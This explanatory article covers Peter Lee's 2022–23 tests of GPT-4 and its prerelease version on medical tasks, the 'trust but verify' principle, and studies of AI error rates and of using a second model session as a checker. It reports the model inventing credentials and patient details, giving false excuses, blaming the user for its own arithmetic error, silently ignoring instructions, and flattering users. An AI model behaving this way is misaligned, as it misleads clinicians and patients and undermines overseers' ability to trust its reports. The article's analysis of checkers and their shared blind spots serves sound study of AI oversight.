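# Peter Lee on GPT-4's medical errors and the "trust but verify" principle

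## Who is Peter Lee, and what did he test?

GPT-4 is a general-purpose language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Peter Lee, a computer scientist who ran research at OpenAI's partner Microsoft, had spent more than six months before the release trying an unreleased version on medical work such as writing up consultations, answering exam questions and explaining research papers. He became convinced that it would change medicine. He also saw it invent facts, make arithmetic errors and defend its mistakes in fluent, confident prose, and he concluded that nobody should use its medical output without checking it, a rule known as "trust but verify".

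Lee published his findings in 2023 in a report and a book. He wrote the report, *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, with Sébastien Bubeck and Joseph Petro for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He wrote the book, *The AI Revolution in Medicine*, with the journalist Carey Goldberg and the physician Isaac Kohane. In 2025 he revisited the book's predictions in a Microsoft Research podcast series, *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*. GPT-4 is long out of date. In a May 2025 episode of the series, Lee described newer models that often solved problems at PhD level, and later models have since surpassed those.

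### Lee's career

According to Microsoft's biography, Lee was a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and head of its computer science department between 1987 and 2010. He also set up a technology office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, before joining Microsoft in 2010. There he led Microsoft Research, the company's worldwide laboratories, and later became president of Microsoft Science, which uses AI to speed up discovery in the physical, biological and medical sciences. In October, Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team* that Lee was leaving the company after 16 years to become an AI advisor in Formula 1 racing. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft’s top science exec is leaving to fulfill a childhood dream*, describes a newly created role that covers physics problems for the car and how the sport's regulators might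 govern AI.

Lee knows the business of medicine well. He is a member of the National Academy of Medicine and a trustee of the Mayo Clinic. But he is not a physician, as he tells readers in the book, so he needed a doctor for judgements about diagnosis. The errors in his own chapters are mostly ones that a lay reader can confirm, such as a number in a medical note that appears nowhere in the conversation the note summarises.

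### How he came to test Davinci3

At a 2023 book event at Harvard's Countway Library, Lee said that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought him into the project at the end of the summer of 2022. The model was still secret and codenamed Davinci3. His first response was disbelief. He recalls in the introduction to *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* that he then grew annoyed with colleagues at Microsoft Research, who he thought were falling for a trick, and worried that Microsoft was about to make a big bet on the model. He was amazed only after using it himself.

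Altman writes in his foreword to the book that he and Scott gave a small number of people early access to learn what the model would mean for a few important fields, including medicine. Lee says both companies assigned him to find out how Davinci3, and later systems like it, might affect healthcare and transform medical research. This very open assignment did not call for a clinical trial or a safety audit, and Lee did not produce either one.

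By the autumn he felt out of his depth and called Kohane, a pediatric endocrinologist who chairs the department of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School. Kohane had worked on AI since his doctorate in the 1980s and had heard big promises about it before. He was politely skeptical until he got access to the model. He then took it through a case from his own practice, a newborn with ambiguous genitalia, and it followed the workup step by step from imaging to molecular diagnosis.

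At the end of November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a public chat service built on an earlier model. Lee recounted in the May 2025 episode that three or four days later, a colleague who ran a clinic wrote to say that the receptionist was already using it to write after-visit notes to patients. Lee and Kohane knew enough about the technology's failures to think that doctors urgently needed an account of what it could and could not do, so they spent the December holidays writing one.

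### Models, prompts, sessions and hallucinations

A language model works by predicting the next piece of a text. Applied Health Intelligence's *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence* gives the standard account. The pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or a chunk of a word. The model picks every new token from a probability distribution, which depends on its parameters (the numbers it acquired in training) and on its context window (the text in front of it at that moment). If x₁ … xₙ are the tokens in the window and θ stands for the parameters, the model computes

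P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁ … xₙ; θ),

picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. Since there is usually some chance in the picking, the same question can bring different answers on different tries.

A prompt is whatever the user types in. A session is one continuous conversation, and the window holds its earlier prompts and answers, which lets the model keep track of a subject. In an example from the book, Lee asks what metformin is, gets the answer that it is a diabetes drug, and then asks whether anyone with type 2 diabetes can take "it". The model can connect "it" with metformin because the word is still in the window.

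The conversation leaves no trace in the parameters. When the user opens a new session, θ is the same as before but the window no longer contains the old exchange, so the model has nothing to tell it that the exchange took place. Anyone who wants a new session to comment on an old one has to paste the old text in. (Some later chat products save notes from past conversations and insert them into new ones, which is the same pasting done automatically.)

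This procedure can produce sentences that are probable but false. A hallucination is a statement that the model makes up and presents as fact. For instance, when Lee asked Davinci3 how it had learned so much about metformin, it replied that it had a master's degree in public health.

GPT-4 had no special medical training. Lee and colleagues state in the journal report that its training text came entirely from open internet sources, including medical texts and research papers, and contained no private patient records. Kohane was less comfortable with the training data, saying at the Countway Library that outsiders did not know which sources, medical or otherwise, had gone into the model. He expected the medical profession to object.

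### How he worked

Lee reports thousands of chat sessions with Davinci3, most of which followed no protocol. Goldberg, who watched the two scientists work, said at the same event that much of the book consists of them "throwing stuff at GPT-4 and seeing what it does", as anyone could. They also tested the model more systematically. Lee and his colleagues gave it a full set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, of which it answered more than 90 percent correctly, and Lee ran it through published puzzles that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to expose a lack of common sense. But the medical conversations for which the book is known are single cases, which can show that a kind of error happens but not how often.

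For these conversations Lee adopted a rule he calls "first shot," under which the book mostly prints the first answer the model gave. He explains in his second chapter that OpenAI's interface had a button for regenerating a response, so an author could press it a few times and choose the most pleasing version. Lee compares this to giving a job applicant several chances at the same question. The authors often shortened the model's answers but say they never altered them, and they left the spelling mistakes in their own prompts. The rule stops an author from choosing among answers to one question, but the authors still chose which conversations to print.

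The model also changed while they were writing. OpenAI was still adjusting Davinci3's behaviour, and the early version's replies were far more argumentative and scolding than those of the public release. The book opens with one such reply. Lee had asked Davinci3 to play Kohane in a conversation with Kohane's elderly mother, and it objected that the two of them deserved better. Lee and Kohane both admit they miss this version, although Lee thinks the politer one is safer for medicine.

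The book prints Davinci3's words in a different typeface from GPT-4's, so readers can tell which model made which mistake. The journal report uses the name GPT-4 throughout, even though Lee and colleagues ran its examples on the prerelease version in December 2022. The same faulty medical note is therefore attributed to GPT-4 in the journal and to Davinci3 in the book. Lee and colleagues do state in the report which version they used, and they reran the examples on the public release for an appendix. They warn that the model's behaviour could keep changing, for better or worse.

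### The report, the book and the podcast

The journal report came out on 30 March 2023 and runs to seven pages. After a short introduction to chatbots, it covers three uses: writing a medical note from the transcript of a consultation, answering a licensing exam question, and giving a "curbside consult", the quick, informal advice one doctor asks of another. The closing pages leave open how far a user can trust GPT-4, how much fact-checking its writing needs, and how much of that checking GPT-4 could do itself.

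Pearson lists 14 April 2023 as the publication date of the electronic edition of the book, Lee, Goldberg and Kohane's *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023). The ten-chapter book has a more urgent tone. Its prologue describes an invented day in the life of a hospital doctor who consults GPT-4 throughout. It ends with three claims: that the model could greatly improve medicine, that its risks call for testing at once on the widest possible scale, and that work on broad access must start immediately. Lee wrote the first three chapters. He returned to the model's limits in the sixth, where O'Reilly's listing of the book shows a section headed "Caution! GPT-4 makes subtle errors".

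The podcast series ran from 20 March to 21 August 2025, with an introduction and eleven episodes. Lee talked to hospital doctors, software developers, patient advocates, ethicists, medical students and Bill Gates, and twice to Goldberg and Kohane to compare the book with what had happened since. In the first discussion with Goldberg and Kohane, he said that they had all missed the problem of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. Davinci3, if anything, had erred the other way. In the second, the series finale, he said that the book had been "fixated" on the individual doctor, nurse or patient, and that he had never considered the care team or the health system as a whole.

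### Lee's interest in the outcome

Lee was assessing a product in which his employer had a large stake. In the journal report, he and his colleagues write, "we admit our bias as employees of the entities that created GPT-4". Lee and Bubeck worked for Microsoft Research, and Petro worked for Nuance Communications, which Microsoft had bought in 2021. Nuance sells software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, and note-taking is the report's first example. In the book, Lee says that clinical paperwork is a business opportunity for Microsoft. He also had a managerial interest. As head of Microsoft Research, he oversaw teams developing new lines of business, the largest of them in healthcare and life sciences, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Peter Lee, PhD*.

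According to the book's authors' note, Harvard Medical School, Microsoft and OpenAI had no editorial control. Lee said at the Countway Library that Microsoft's public relations staff had hated the project, and that he and Kohane had worried that readers would take it for a sales pitch. That worry was one reason for bringing in an independent journalist. The book still had ties to the companies, since OpenAI's chief executive wrote the foreword and the companies had allowed Lee and his co-authors early access to GPT-4. The journal also named Kohane as a guest editor of its "AI in Medicine" series, which included Lee's report.

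All of this is a reason to want outside evidence for Lee's optimism, including his optimism about the remedies. It gives little reason to doubt the mistakes he reported, because they made his employer's product look bad.

### Who said "trust but verify"?

The phrase "trust but verify" is Kohane's in the book, though people often attribute it to Lee. It is the title of chapter 4, and the blogger Philip Greenspun names Kohane as the chapter's author in his review, *new book on chatgpt in medicine* (2023). This is consistent with Lee's own chapters, where he refers readers to "Zak", as he calls Kohane, in chapter 4 for the model's skill in diagnosis and for ways to assess its reliability. In the May 2025 episode, Lee said he thought Kohane had used the phrase in their book, and explained it as always having a human in the loop.

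In chapter 3 of the book, Lee describes how Davinci3 ignored part of an instruction without saying so and offered an excuse when he noticed. He writes that the danger of such behaviour in medicine demands a path to "trusting, but always verifying, GPT-4's outputs", his own wording of the "trust but verify" principle.

Lee's version of verification has two parts. One is human review, in which a clinician reads the model's output and corrects it before anyone uses it. Lee holds that this will always be necessary. The other is the second-session check, in which the user gives the output to a fresh session of the same model and asks it to find errors. Lee imagined this check growing into a permanent role, an "AI verifier" that would check the work of the doctor, the patient and the AI assistant.

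## What mistakes did Lee report, and how common were they?

Lee argues that the model's answers need checking, and his evidence is a small number of printed conversations in which Davinci3 or GPT-4 made mistakes. He comments on most of these errors, but his second chapter also contains a few that he doesn't comment on.

### The invented degree

In the exchange that Lee and colleagues print, Davinci3's answer about metformin included claims that it had a master's degree in public health, had volunteered with diabetes charities, and had type 2 diabetes in its family. Lee wrote back that he was pretty sure it had never received such a degree, and asked why it had claimed one. It replied that it was "just messing around, trying to sound impressive" and had looked metformin up on Google like anyone else. This explanation was probably invented too, because a language model can only look something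 up if someone has connected it to a search engine.

The public release of GPT-4 answered the same question soberly, saying it had learned from a large body of text that ended in September 2021. Lee still expected it to fabricate things. He found fabrications funny in a chat but alarming in medicine. Davinci3 had also put an invented body mass index into a patient's note.

Lee's tentative explanation is that fabrication is related to one of the model's more useful abilities, imagining what someone else is going through. His example is a licensing exam question about a 12-year-old girl with swollen legs and blood in her urine. When he asked GPT-4 what the girl might be thinking and feeling, it wrote that it could not know, but that she might be scared, uncomfortable and worried about missing more school. The exam question does not describe her feelings, so GPT-4 had to go beyond the facts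 it was given. Training the model never to do that might also prevent answers like this one, not just fabrications like the false degree.

Lee does not test the idea, and next-token prediction can explain the claimed degree without it, since people who say how they learned about a drug often mention their training. The difference between the two answers also matters to the user, because GPT-4 labelled the girl's feelings as a guess, while Davinci3 stated the degree as a fact.

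### The wrong correlation

Kohane gave GPT-4 ten days of a patient's salt intake and systolic blood pressure, and asked whether the salt had caused the pressure to rise. GPT-4 answered well. Both series went up, it wrote, but that did not establish a cause, and other factors could be responsible. He then asked how strongly the two were correlated. The usual measure is the Pearson coefficient,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

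where xᵢ and yᵢ are the salt intake and blood pressure on day i, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means that the points lie close to a rising straight line. GPT-4 put it at 0.88. With Kohane's data the sum on top is about 23,854, and the two sums under the root are about 824,221 and 732.2, so r = 23,854 / 24,567 = 0.97.

Kohane told GPT-4 that he had got 0.97 and asked why its figure was so different. It suggested that he might have entered the data incorrectly, used another formula such as Spearman's rank correlation, or rounded differently. Spearman's formula would have given exactly 1, not 0.97, because it compares only the order of the values, and salt and pressure both rose every day. Rounding could not plausibly explain a gap of 0.09 in data this precise. GPT-4 accepted 0.97 only after Kohane pasted in the code and output from R, a statistics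 program. It then explained that it had forgotten to square one of the terms in the sum of squared deviations.

This explanation is also false. The squared deviations are in the denominator, and all but one of the deviations are larger than 1, so leaving one of those unsquared makes the denominator smaller and r larger. On the last day, for example, the blood pressure was 12.573 above average. Leaving that deviation unsquared adds 12.573 to the blood pressure sum instead of about 158, so the denominator falls from 24,567 to about 21,991 and r comes out at 1.08, which is impossible for a correlation. The one deviation smaller than 1, 0.003 for blood pressure on the sixth day, makes no visible difference if left unsquared. To get 0.88, GPT-4 would have needed a denominator about 10 percent too large.

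Lee writes that GPT-4 either made up its reason for the mistake or committed a "hallucination by omission", and the arithmetic makes the first explanation more likely. A model without a calculator writes a coefficient token by token, and it explains its mistakes the same way. The only record of the first calculation in the context window was the answer, 0.88. Many current chatbots can avoid this failure by writing and running a short program.

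Lee concludes from the episode that users should be most alert when GPT-4 responds that they have made a mistake, because it usually treats itself as right and the user as wrong.

### The unfinished poem

In the autumn of 2022, Lee asked Davinci3 to rewrite eight lines by the rapper Black Thought so that every line had an internal rhyme. Davinci3 wrote that it did not want to ruin or disrespect the original, then produced eight lines. Lee pointed out that the last one had no internal rhyme. Davinci3 agreed, and wrote that this was one of the most important lines in the poem and it hadn't wanted to "mess with it too much". But it had already added "is a keen thrust" to the end of the line.

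Lee was bothered that Davinci3 had not done as he asked and had given no warning. In the May 2025 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast, he recalled that the early version was not very good at following instructions and would "silently disobey".

Mistakes matter more in a medical summary than in a poem, and an omission can be harder to spot than an invention. Someone may question a wrong number they see on the page, but a reader who does not know the patient's record has no way to notice that an allergy is missing.

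### Mistakes the book does not mention

Lee warns that GPT-4's wrong answers "almost always look right". His second chapter includes three such answers, all of which he presents as examples of what GPT-4 can do.

In the first example, Lee asked GPT-4 to interpret a notice from a US health insurer explaining what it had paid. According to the reply, as printed in the book's review copy, the provider billed $160.00, the plan allowed $116.62 and paid $102.23, and the patient owed $24.39. But the plan's payment and the patient's share add up to $126.62, ten dollars more than the allowed amount. Subtracting the $33.38 that the reply lists as "adjustments" from the bill also gives $126.62, so the allowed amount almost certainly has one wrong digit. The reply alone doesn't show whether the error came from the notice, from how the authors entered it, or from GPT-4.

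Regardless of what is in the notice, GPT-4 made another error when it wrote that the patient's $24.39 "includes" the $33.38 in adjustments, which is a larger amount. An adjustment of this kind is normally a discount, which the patient does not owe.

Lee also asked GPT-4 for statistics on how much time doctors and nurses spend on paperwork, and it listed four studies and surveys. Lee added footnotes to the sources, but three of them don't match GPT-4's citations. GPT-4 cited a 2016 article in *Health Affairs*, but the footnoted article is from April 2017. It cited a 2020 survey by the American Nurses Association, but the footnoted survey is from 2022. It attributed a finding about nurses to the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, but the footnoted article is from *Applied Clinical Informatics*. Either GPT-4 got the references wrong or Lee footnoted different studies from the ones GPT-4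 cited.

The remaining case is the most worrying for a hospital. A doctor had said she wanted to check a patient's electrolytes and blood count, and Lee asked GPT-4 to write the test orders in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, for the hospital's record system. GPT-4 instead wrote an entry for a test result, marked it as final and gave a value of 7.2 millimoles per litre, although nobody had done the test. An electrolytes panel also measures several substances, so a single number could not be its result. The patient field contains the word "example", which suggests GPT-4 was reproducing a template, but Lee had asked for something to load into the system.

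Lee's rule about being alert when the model disagrees would not have helped with any of these replies, because none of them contradicted anyone. To find the errors, a reader had to add up the figures, look up the references or know what the code meant.

### Stanford's test in 2023

Single conversations like these don't give an error rate. The day after Lee's journal report appeared, researchers published some numbers in Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* (2023). They found Lee's examples promising but objected that the examples offered no quantitative evaluation.

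The researchers took 64 questions from a collection of about 150 that came up while Stanford doctors were treating patients. An expert service had already answered them by analysing the records of earlier patients. One question was whether people taking ibuprofen reach a different peak blood glucose from people taking acetaminophen. Twelve clinicians read GPT-4's first answers and judged whether each answer contained anything wrong enough to harm a patient, and whether it would lead them to the same action as the service's answer.

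The clinicians rated 93 percent of GPT-4's answers safe. They considered the rest harmful mainly because of invented citations, which Lee's list of paperwork studies also seems to contain. Only 41 percent of the answers agreed with the known answer, and the clinicians could not tell for another 29 percent, which leaves 30 percent that disagreed. For GPT-3.5, the older model, 91 percent of answers were rated safe but only 21 percent agreed with the known answer.

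The gap between "safe" and "in agreement" is large partly because a vague answer can be harmless but useless. Matching the experts was also hard for GPT-4 because they had used patient data that it did not have. The results were preliminary.

The group also put the same questions to GPT-4 repeatedly over several days and compared the answers by Jaccard similarity, the share of distinct words that two texts have in common, which is 1 when the vocabulary is identical. The average for GPT-4 was 0.29. Differently worded answers can give the same advice, but sometimes the substance changed too. GPT-4 once said, in answer to the ibuprofen question, that there was no significant difference between the drugs, and another time that the evidence was limited and both might have small effects. Lee's "first shot" is one of the varying answers GPT-4 could give to the same question.

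### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have often looked at summaries of medical records, where a researcher can check each statement against the chart. Estimates of how often AI makes things up vary widely, in part because the studies count different things.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports on 100 randomly chosen emergency visits in San Francisco. The results came out in June 2025 but belong with the history because the model was still GPT-4. The study counted three kinds of error separately. Ten percent of the summaries misstated something in the record, 42 percent contained a hallucination and 47 percent left out relevant clinical information. A third had no errors. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for the patient's care, and omissions were most common in the patient's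 history and physical examination.

A rate of 42 percent sounds disastrous, but the unit here is the whole summary, and one invented detail is enough to put a summary on the list. If each statement has a probability p of being invented, and a summary contains n statements, then the chance of at least one invention is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

provided the errors are independent. For a summary of 40 statements (a number chosen for illustration), a p of only 1.35 percent gives 42 percent. The same model could therefore have a hallucination rate of about 1 percent or about 40 percent, depending on whether the researcher counts statements or documents.

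An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues counts individual claims and reports a much higher rate. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the results. The preprint evaluates a tool that writes summaries inside the electronic health records supplied by Epic, a large company in that field. The researchers collected 706 summaries from seven hospitals and built an automated detector that split each one into single claims. In the 671 summaries not used to develop or validate the detector, it flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

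Some of the flagged claims may not have been invented, though. The researchers checked the detector against physicians on only five summaries, and the two agreed on 96.95 percent of the 295 claims, differing on nine. If the detector was wrong equally often elsewhere, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 15 percent, and five summaries are little evidence even for that range. The summarization tool also used an average of only 5.8 percent of the notes available for each patient, so omissions may be a bigger problem than invented claims. When the researchers had it write the same summary again, the two versions had the same meaning in 37.9 percent of pairs.

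Doctors at Stanford gave a milder account of a different tool, which gave them a draft discharge summary every day to edit or ignore. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, they reported some omissions and inaccuracies but found hallucinations rare. The Stanford tool may be better, but the two methods could also give very different rates for the same text, because busy doctors report the errors they notice, while a detector checks every claim.

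Doctors also make mistakes in their summaries, so the fairest way to judge the AI's errors is to compare them with doctors' errors. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compares the two for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers found the quality comparable and had no preference, but the AI's summaries were more likely to contain errors. In a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York, senior physicians also flagged more inaccuracies in AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

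Most of these errors would do little harm. The AI's summaries received low harm scores in the discharge study, and Kornblith reports an average harm score of 0.57 on a scale up to 7 in the emergency study, with only three errors at or above the level of potential permanent harm. Even rare errors matter, however, when the summaries are used so widely. In January 2026 an Epic spokesperson said the company's patient summaries were used over 16 million times a month, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), so one dangerous error in every thousand summaries would mean over 16,000 a month.

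### What Lee changed his mind about

Lee told Goldberg on the Microsoft Research podcast that by May 2025 hallucination rates in base models, which come straight out of the main training on text, had fallen dramatically on every benchmark. He said hallucination had returned as a problem in reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and were then hallucinating more than the simpler models. He gave no figures, and he added that evaluation had not become much deeper since he and his co-authors relied on licensing exam scores.

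Lee had also been too hopeful about retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents, such as parts of a patient's chart, and gives them to the model before it answers. When he first came across the technique, a few months after writing the book, he thought it would solve hallucination altogether, but that turned out to be a lot harder. Seth Hain, who leads research and development at Epic, described the technique on the podcast as somewhat brittle. If the software fetches the wrong notes, the model has to write its summary without the information it needs.

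Kohane was less worried about hallucination, because doctors mostly use a chatbot to jog their memory and then judge the answer for themselves. He was more concerned about answers that change with the person asking. He and his colleagues had told GPT-4 about a boy who was short, though not abnormally so, with growth hormone at the low end. When they told GPT-4 that it was a pediatric endocrinologist, it argued that the boy should receive growth hormone. When they told it in a separate session that it worked for the insurer, it argued that he should not, and Kohane thought the insurer's reasons were scientifically better. Someone checking for false statements could pass both answers.

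The book missed a related problem, sycophancy. The early version of GPT-4 had argued so hard with Kohane about biology that he had to bring references, and he said this made him trust it more. Developers want a model that will carry out a long task faithfully, without silently disobeying instructions as Davinci3 did. Lee suspects that training for this may also have made later models too agreeable.

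This weakens the warning sign he offered readers. A user who treats disagreement as the warning sign will be less careful when the model agrees, and a sycophantic model agrees too easily. GPT-4 at least kept to its answer until Kohane produced his code. A more agreeable model might have accepted 0.97, or a wrong number, as soon as he objected.

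## Can a second session of the model catch the first one's mistakes?

When a user asks "are you sure?", a chatbot may defend a wrong answer or apologise for a right one, depending on the model. To avoid this, Lee has a fresh session look for the errors. In the medical example that he and his colleagues published, this method found some errors but missed several others, and the corrected note contains a new error.

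### How the check works

For a medical note, the check has four steps:

1. Open a new session.
2. Paste in the source, such as the transcript of the consultation, together with the note.
3. Ask which facts in the note do not appear explicitly in the source.
4. Read the reply and decide what to change.

Lee and colleagues give two reasons for this in the book: GPT-4 seems to have a hard time "admitting its own mistakes" within a session, and a separate session seems to make them easier to spot. Lee also thought GPT-4 was good at reviewing text, whether a person or a model had written it. With this method, the user also doesn't have to suspect an error beforehand, whereas Kohane could challenge the wrong correlation only because he had already worked out the right one.

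The first reason is plausible because of how language models generate text. In the original session, the context window contains the model's own claim, stated as fact, and text that agrees with the claim is a likely continuation. In a new session, the same claim is in a document that the model is instructed to check for faults, so criticism becomes more likely.

Both sessions, however, use the same parameters. Starting a new session can remove errors that came from the earlier conversation or from an unlucky choice of token, but any falsehoods or faulty patterns the model learned in training are still present.

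The "AI verifier" that Lee imagined would also check doctors, because they too can miscalculate a number or forget to record it when writing a note by hand. In the book's fictional prologue, for example, a hospital doctor asks GPT-4 to look for gaps in her patients' care. It finds one patient overdue for a colonoscopy, another who needs a statin and a third who is five years late for a blood lipid test. The doctor then spends an hour and a half with the patients, partly to make sure GPT-4 was right.

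### Meg's visit

The medical example in Lee and colleagues' journal report is a consultation with "Meg", a 20-year-old student and runner whose mother and nutritionist are worried about her eating. Lee's team took the transcript from a public dataset to protect patients' privacy.

The clinician measures Meg's blood pressure at 100/50, her pulse at 52 and her height at 5 feet 5 inches. She has Meg stand on the scale facing away from it and never says the weight aloud. She mentions irregular heart rhythms and downy hair on Meg's back and arms. When she asks whether Meg feels sad, depressed or suicidal, Meg replies that she is busy and not concerned about happiness. The clinician wants to check Meg's electrolytes and blood count, and to bring her mother in to discuss the next step. The transcript ends before the mother enters the room.

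Davinci3 turned this into a medical note. A second session then checked the note against the transcript. After the user supplied Meg's weight and the name of the blood test, that session wrote a revised version. The table compares the printed texts.

| First note | Transcript | Second session's comment | Revised note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index (BMI) of 14.8 | Gives a height but no weight | Flags it, but as a real calculation | Keeps 14.8 |
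| Signs of malnutrition and cardiac complications | Mentions downy hair, irregular rhythms, blood pressure and pulse | Asks for the signs | Lists the signs |
| "Some blood tests" | Names electrolytes and blood count | Asks which tests and why | Names a blood count and adds "her anemia" |
| History of anorexia nervosa and depression | States neither diagnosis | None | Keeps both |
| Denies feeling suicidal | Contains the question but no answer | None | Keeps it |
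| Discussed hospitalization or intensive outpatient treatment with Meg and her mother | Contains no such discussion | None | Keeps it |

Lee and colleagues present the example as a success in which GPT-4 "identified several errors and corrected the note". The revision is better in some ways. It specifies the signs of malnutrition for the next doctor and includes the low blood pressure and pulse that the first note left out.

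The user had asked the second session to find facts in the first note that did not appear explicitly in the transcript. It contains at least five: the BMI, the two diagnoses, the denial of suicidal feelings and the talk about hospitalization. The second session flagged only the BMI, and its other two comments concern vague wording. The diagnoses may well be true, since Meg had been in treatment before, but the transcript still doesn't state them explicitly.

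### The BMI of 14.8

Even with the BMI, the second session caught only part of the error. It described the figure as "calculated from her weight and height" and advised attributing it to the clinician's measurement or estimate, but Davinci3 had made the number up. A doctor who followed this advice would have presented an invented figure as her own measurement or estimate.

The user then told the second session that Meg weighed 87 pounds. For pounds and inches, the formula is

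BMI = 703 × weight / height² = 703 × 87 / 65² = 61,161 / 4,225 ≈ 14.5.

The revised note gives the correct weight and height, "resulting in a BMI of 14.8", but Lee calculates in the book that this BMI would require a weight of about 89 pounds. The 0.3 difference hardly matters for Meg's care, since she is dangerously underweight either way. But the revision is more misleading than the original because it presents a previously unexplained number as the result of a calculation, which few readers will repeat.

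### The unanswered question about suicide

The most serious miss is the statement that Meg denied feeling suicidal. The next doctor would take it to mean that someone asked and Meg said no, when she had avoided the question.

In the book, Lee also asked GPT-4 to assess the doctor's performance during the same visit, which is one of the jobs he had in mind for an AI verifier. It recommended more sensitivity, more open-ended questions and a fuller explanation of the health risks, but did not mention that the doctor had asked about suicide and moved on without an answer. A later GPT-4 note on the visit, which Lee approved, also records Meg as "not suicidal".

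A likely explanation is that doctors' notes often say a patient "denies" suicidal thoughts, so the model is likely to write that phrase whatever the patient said. Such a tendency comes from training, so a new session would have it too.

### The new error

According to the revised note, the clinician ordered the blood count "to assess her anemia and possible bone marrow suppression". Nobody had diagnosed anemia. The user had only named the test, and GPT-4 added the reason. In a request to Meg's insurer elsewhere in the book, GPT-4 wrote more carefully that she "may have" anemia. The revised note presents anemia as a fact, and other doctors could copy the diagnosis into later records.

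The user's message also left out the electrolyte test, mentioning only the blood count. The clinician in the transcript wanted to test electrolytes, which is important for an underweight patient with an irregular heartbeat. The second session had the transcript but did not point out the omission.

Both problems arose because the second session went from checking the note to writing a new one. A new note is as unchecked as the first one was, so a third session would have to read it. It is safer to have the checker list its objections and leave the changes to the clinician.

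The book and the journal report include one other second-session check, in which a new session reviewed the metformin conversation and spotted the invented degree. The prompt had already identified one of the speakers as a chatbot, which made the error much easier to see.

### What shared blind spots would cost

The main objection to Lee's method is that two sessions of the same model tend to miss the same mistakes.

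Suppose that 50 of 1,000 notes contain an error and that a checker catches 80 percent of the errors. It finds 40 and leaves 10. Now suppose that half of the errors are of a kind the model can never see. The checker catches 80 percent of the other 25, which is 20, and leaves 30. In general, if E notes contain an error, the model is blind to a share b of them, and it catches a share c of the rest, the number left is

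E × [1 − c(1 − b)].

Repeating the check helps much less when the sessions share blind spots. If each session's misses are otherwise independent, a second round of checking would reduce the remaining errors from 10 to 2 without blind spots, but only from 30 to 26 with them. With blind spots, at least 25 errors would remain after any number of rounds.

The checker will also flag some correct notes. If it flags 10 percent of the 950 correct ones, that adds 95 false alarms. The share of flags that mark real errors is then 30 percent (40 of 135) without blind spots and 17 percent (20 of 115) with them. A doctor has to look into every flag.

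A note that passes the check is also more likely to contain an error than it seems. Before the check, 5 percent of the notes contain an error. Among the notes that pass, 1.2 percent do if the checker has no blind spots, and 3.4 percent do if it has them.

### Early tests of models as checkers

Researchers began testing GPT-4 as a checker soon after its release. Liu and Shah (2023) wrote 13 short computer science papers, put one deliberate error in each, and asked GPT-4 to check them. It found 7 of the errors, some mathematical and some conceptual. With so few papers, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29 to 77 percent. Every paper contained an error, so the test didn't measure how often GPT-4 would object to a sound one. It also didn't measure how well GPT-4 finds the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, because the researchers wrote the errors.

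Lee's second reason, that GPT-4 is good at reviewing text, was also open to question. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested whether GPT-4 was better at verifying solutions than at producing them, using graph colouring, a puzzle in which connected points must have different colours. They found that detailed criticism of a failed attempt helped little. The improvement came from having more attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct one. Comparing a note with a transcript is a different task from solving a puzzle, so this doesn't refute Lee, but it is a reason to test a model's checking separately from its other skills.

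OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to help the people who grade ChatGPT's answers find mistakes. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* reports that the models still hallucinated and that graders sometimes made mistakes after reading the hallucinations, so a checker can mislead even a careful person.

CriticGPT was trained on short answers, and the work dealt with errors that can be found in one place. Medical errors are often more spread out. A record can correctly list metformin on one page and severe kidney disease on another, and a reader can spot the danger only by considering the two together.

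### Does a fresh session help?

*Cross-Context Review*, a 2026 preprint, tests Lee's main idea directly by comparing review in the original session with review in a new one. The fresh session did better, as Lee would have predicted, but its F1 score was only 28.6 percent. F1 combines precision P, the share of flags that are correct, with recall R, the share of errors found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect checker has an F1 score of 100 percent. In the invented example above, the checker without blind spots scores 43 percent and the one with blind spots scores 24 percent. These scores are only loosely comparable with the reviewer's 28.6 percent, because F1 also depends on how common errors are. Still, a score of 28.6 percent means the reviewer missed many errors, raised many false alarms, or both.

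One reason may be that models are biased toward their own style. Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* describes experiments by Pan and colleagues in which every model favoured its own output, in all the tasks and languages tested. When the models revised their answers, the wording often improved while the substance did not, and the bias grew with each round. In some cases a model rated text more highly when it resembled the model's own writing. A new session removes the earlier conversation but not the note's style, so the bias could remain. Larger models were less biased and better at fixing their mistakes, which is some reason to expect current models to do better than GPT-4.

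For medical text, the best recent figures come from the August 2026 preprint on Epic's record summaries, in which an automated detector disagreed with physicians on only nine of 295 claims. That is weak evidence that the detector catches errors, because most claims in a summary are correct and agreeing about those is easy. At the rate it flagged claims elsewhere, the detector would have flagged only about 35 of the 295, and nine disagreements are a lot relative to 35 flags.

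### When two sessions disagree

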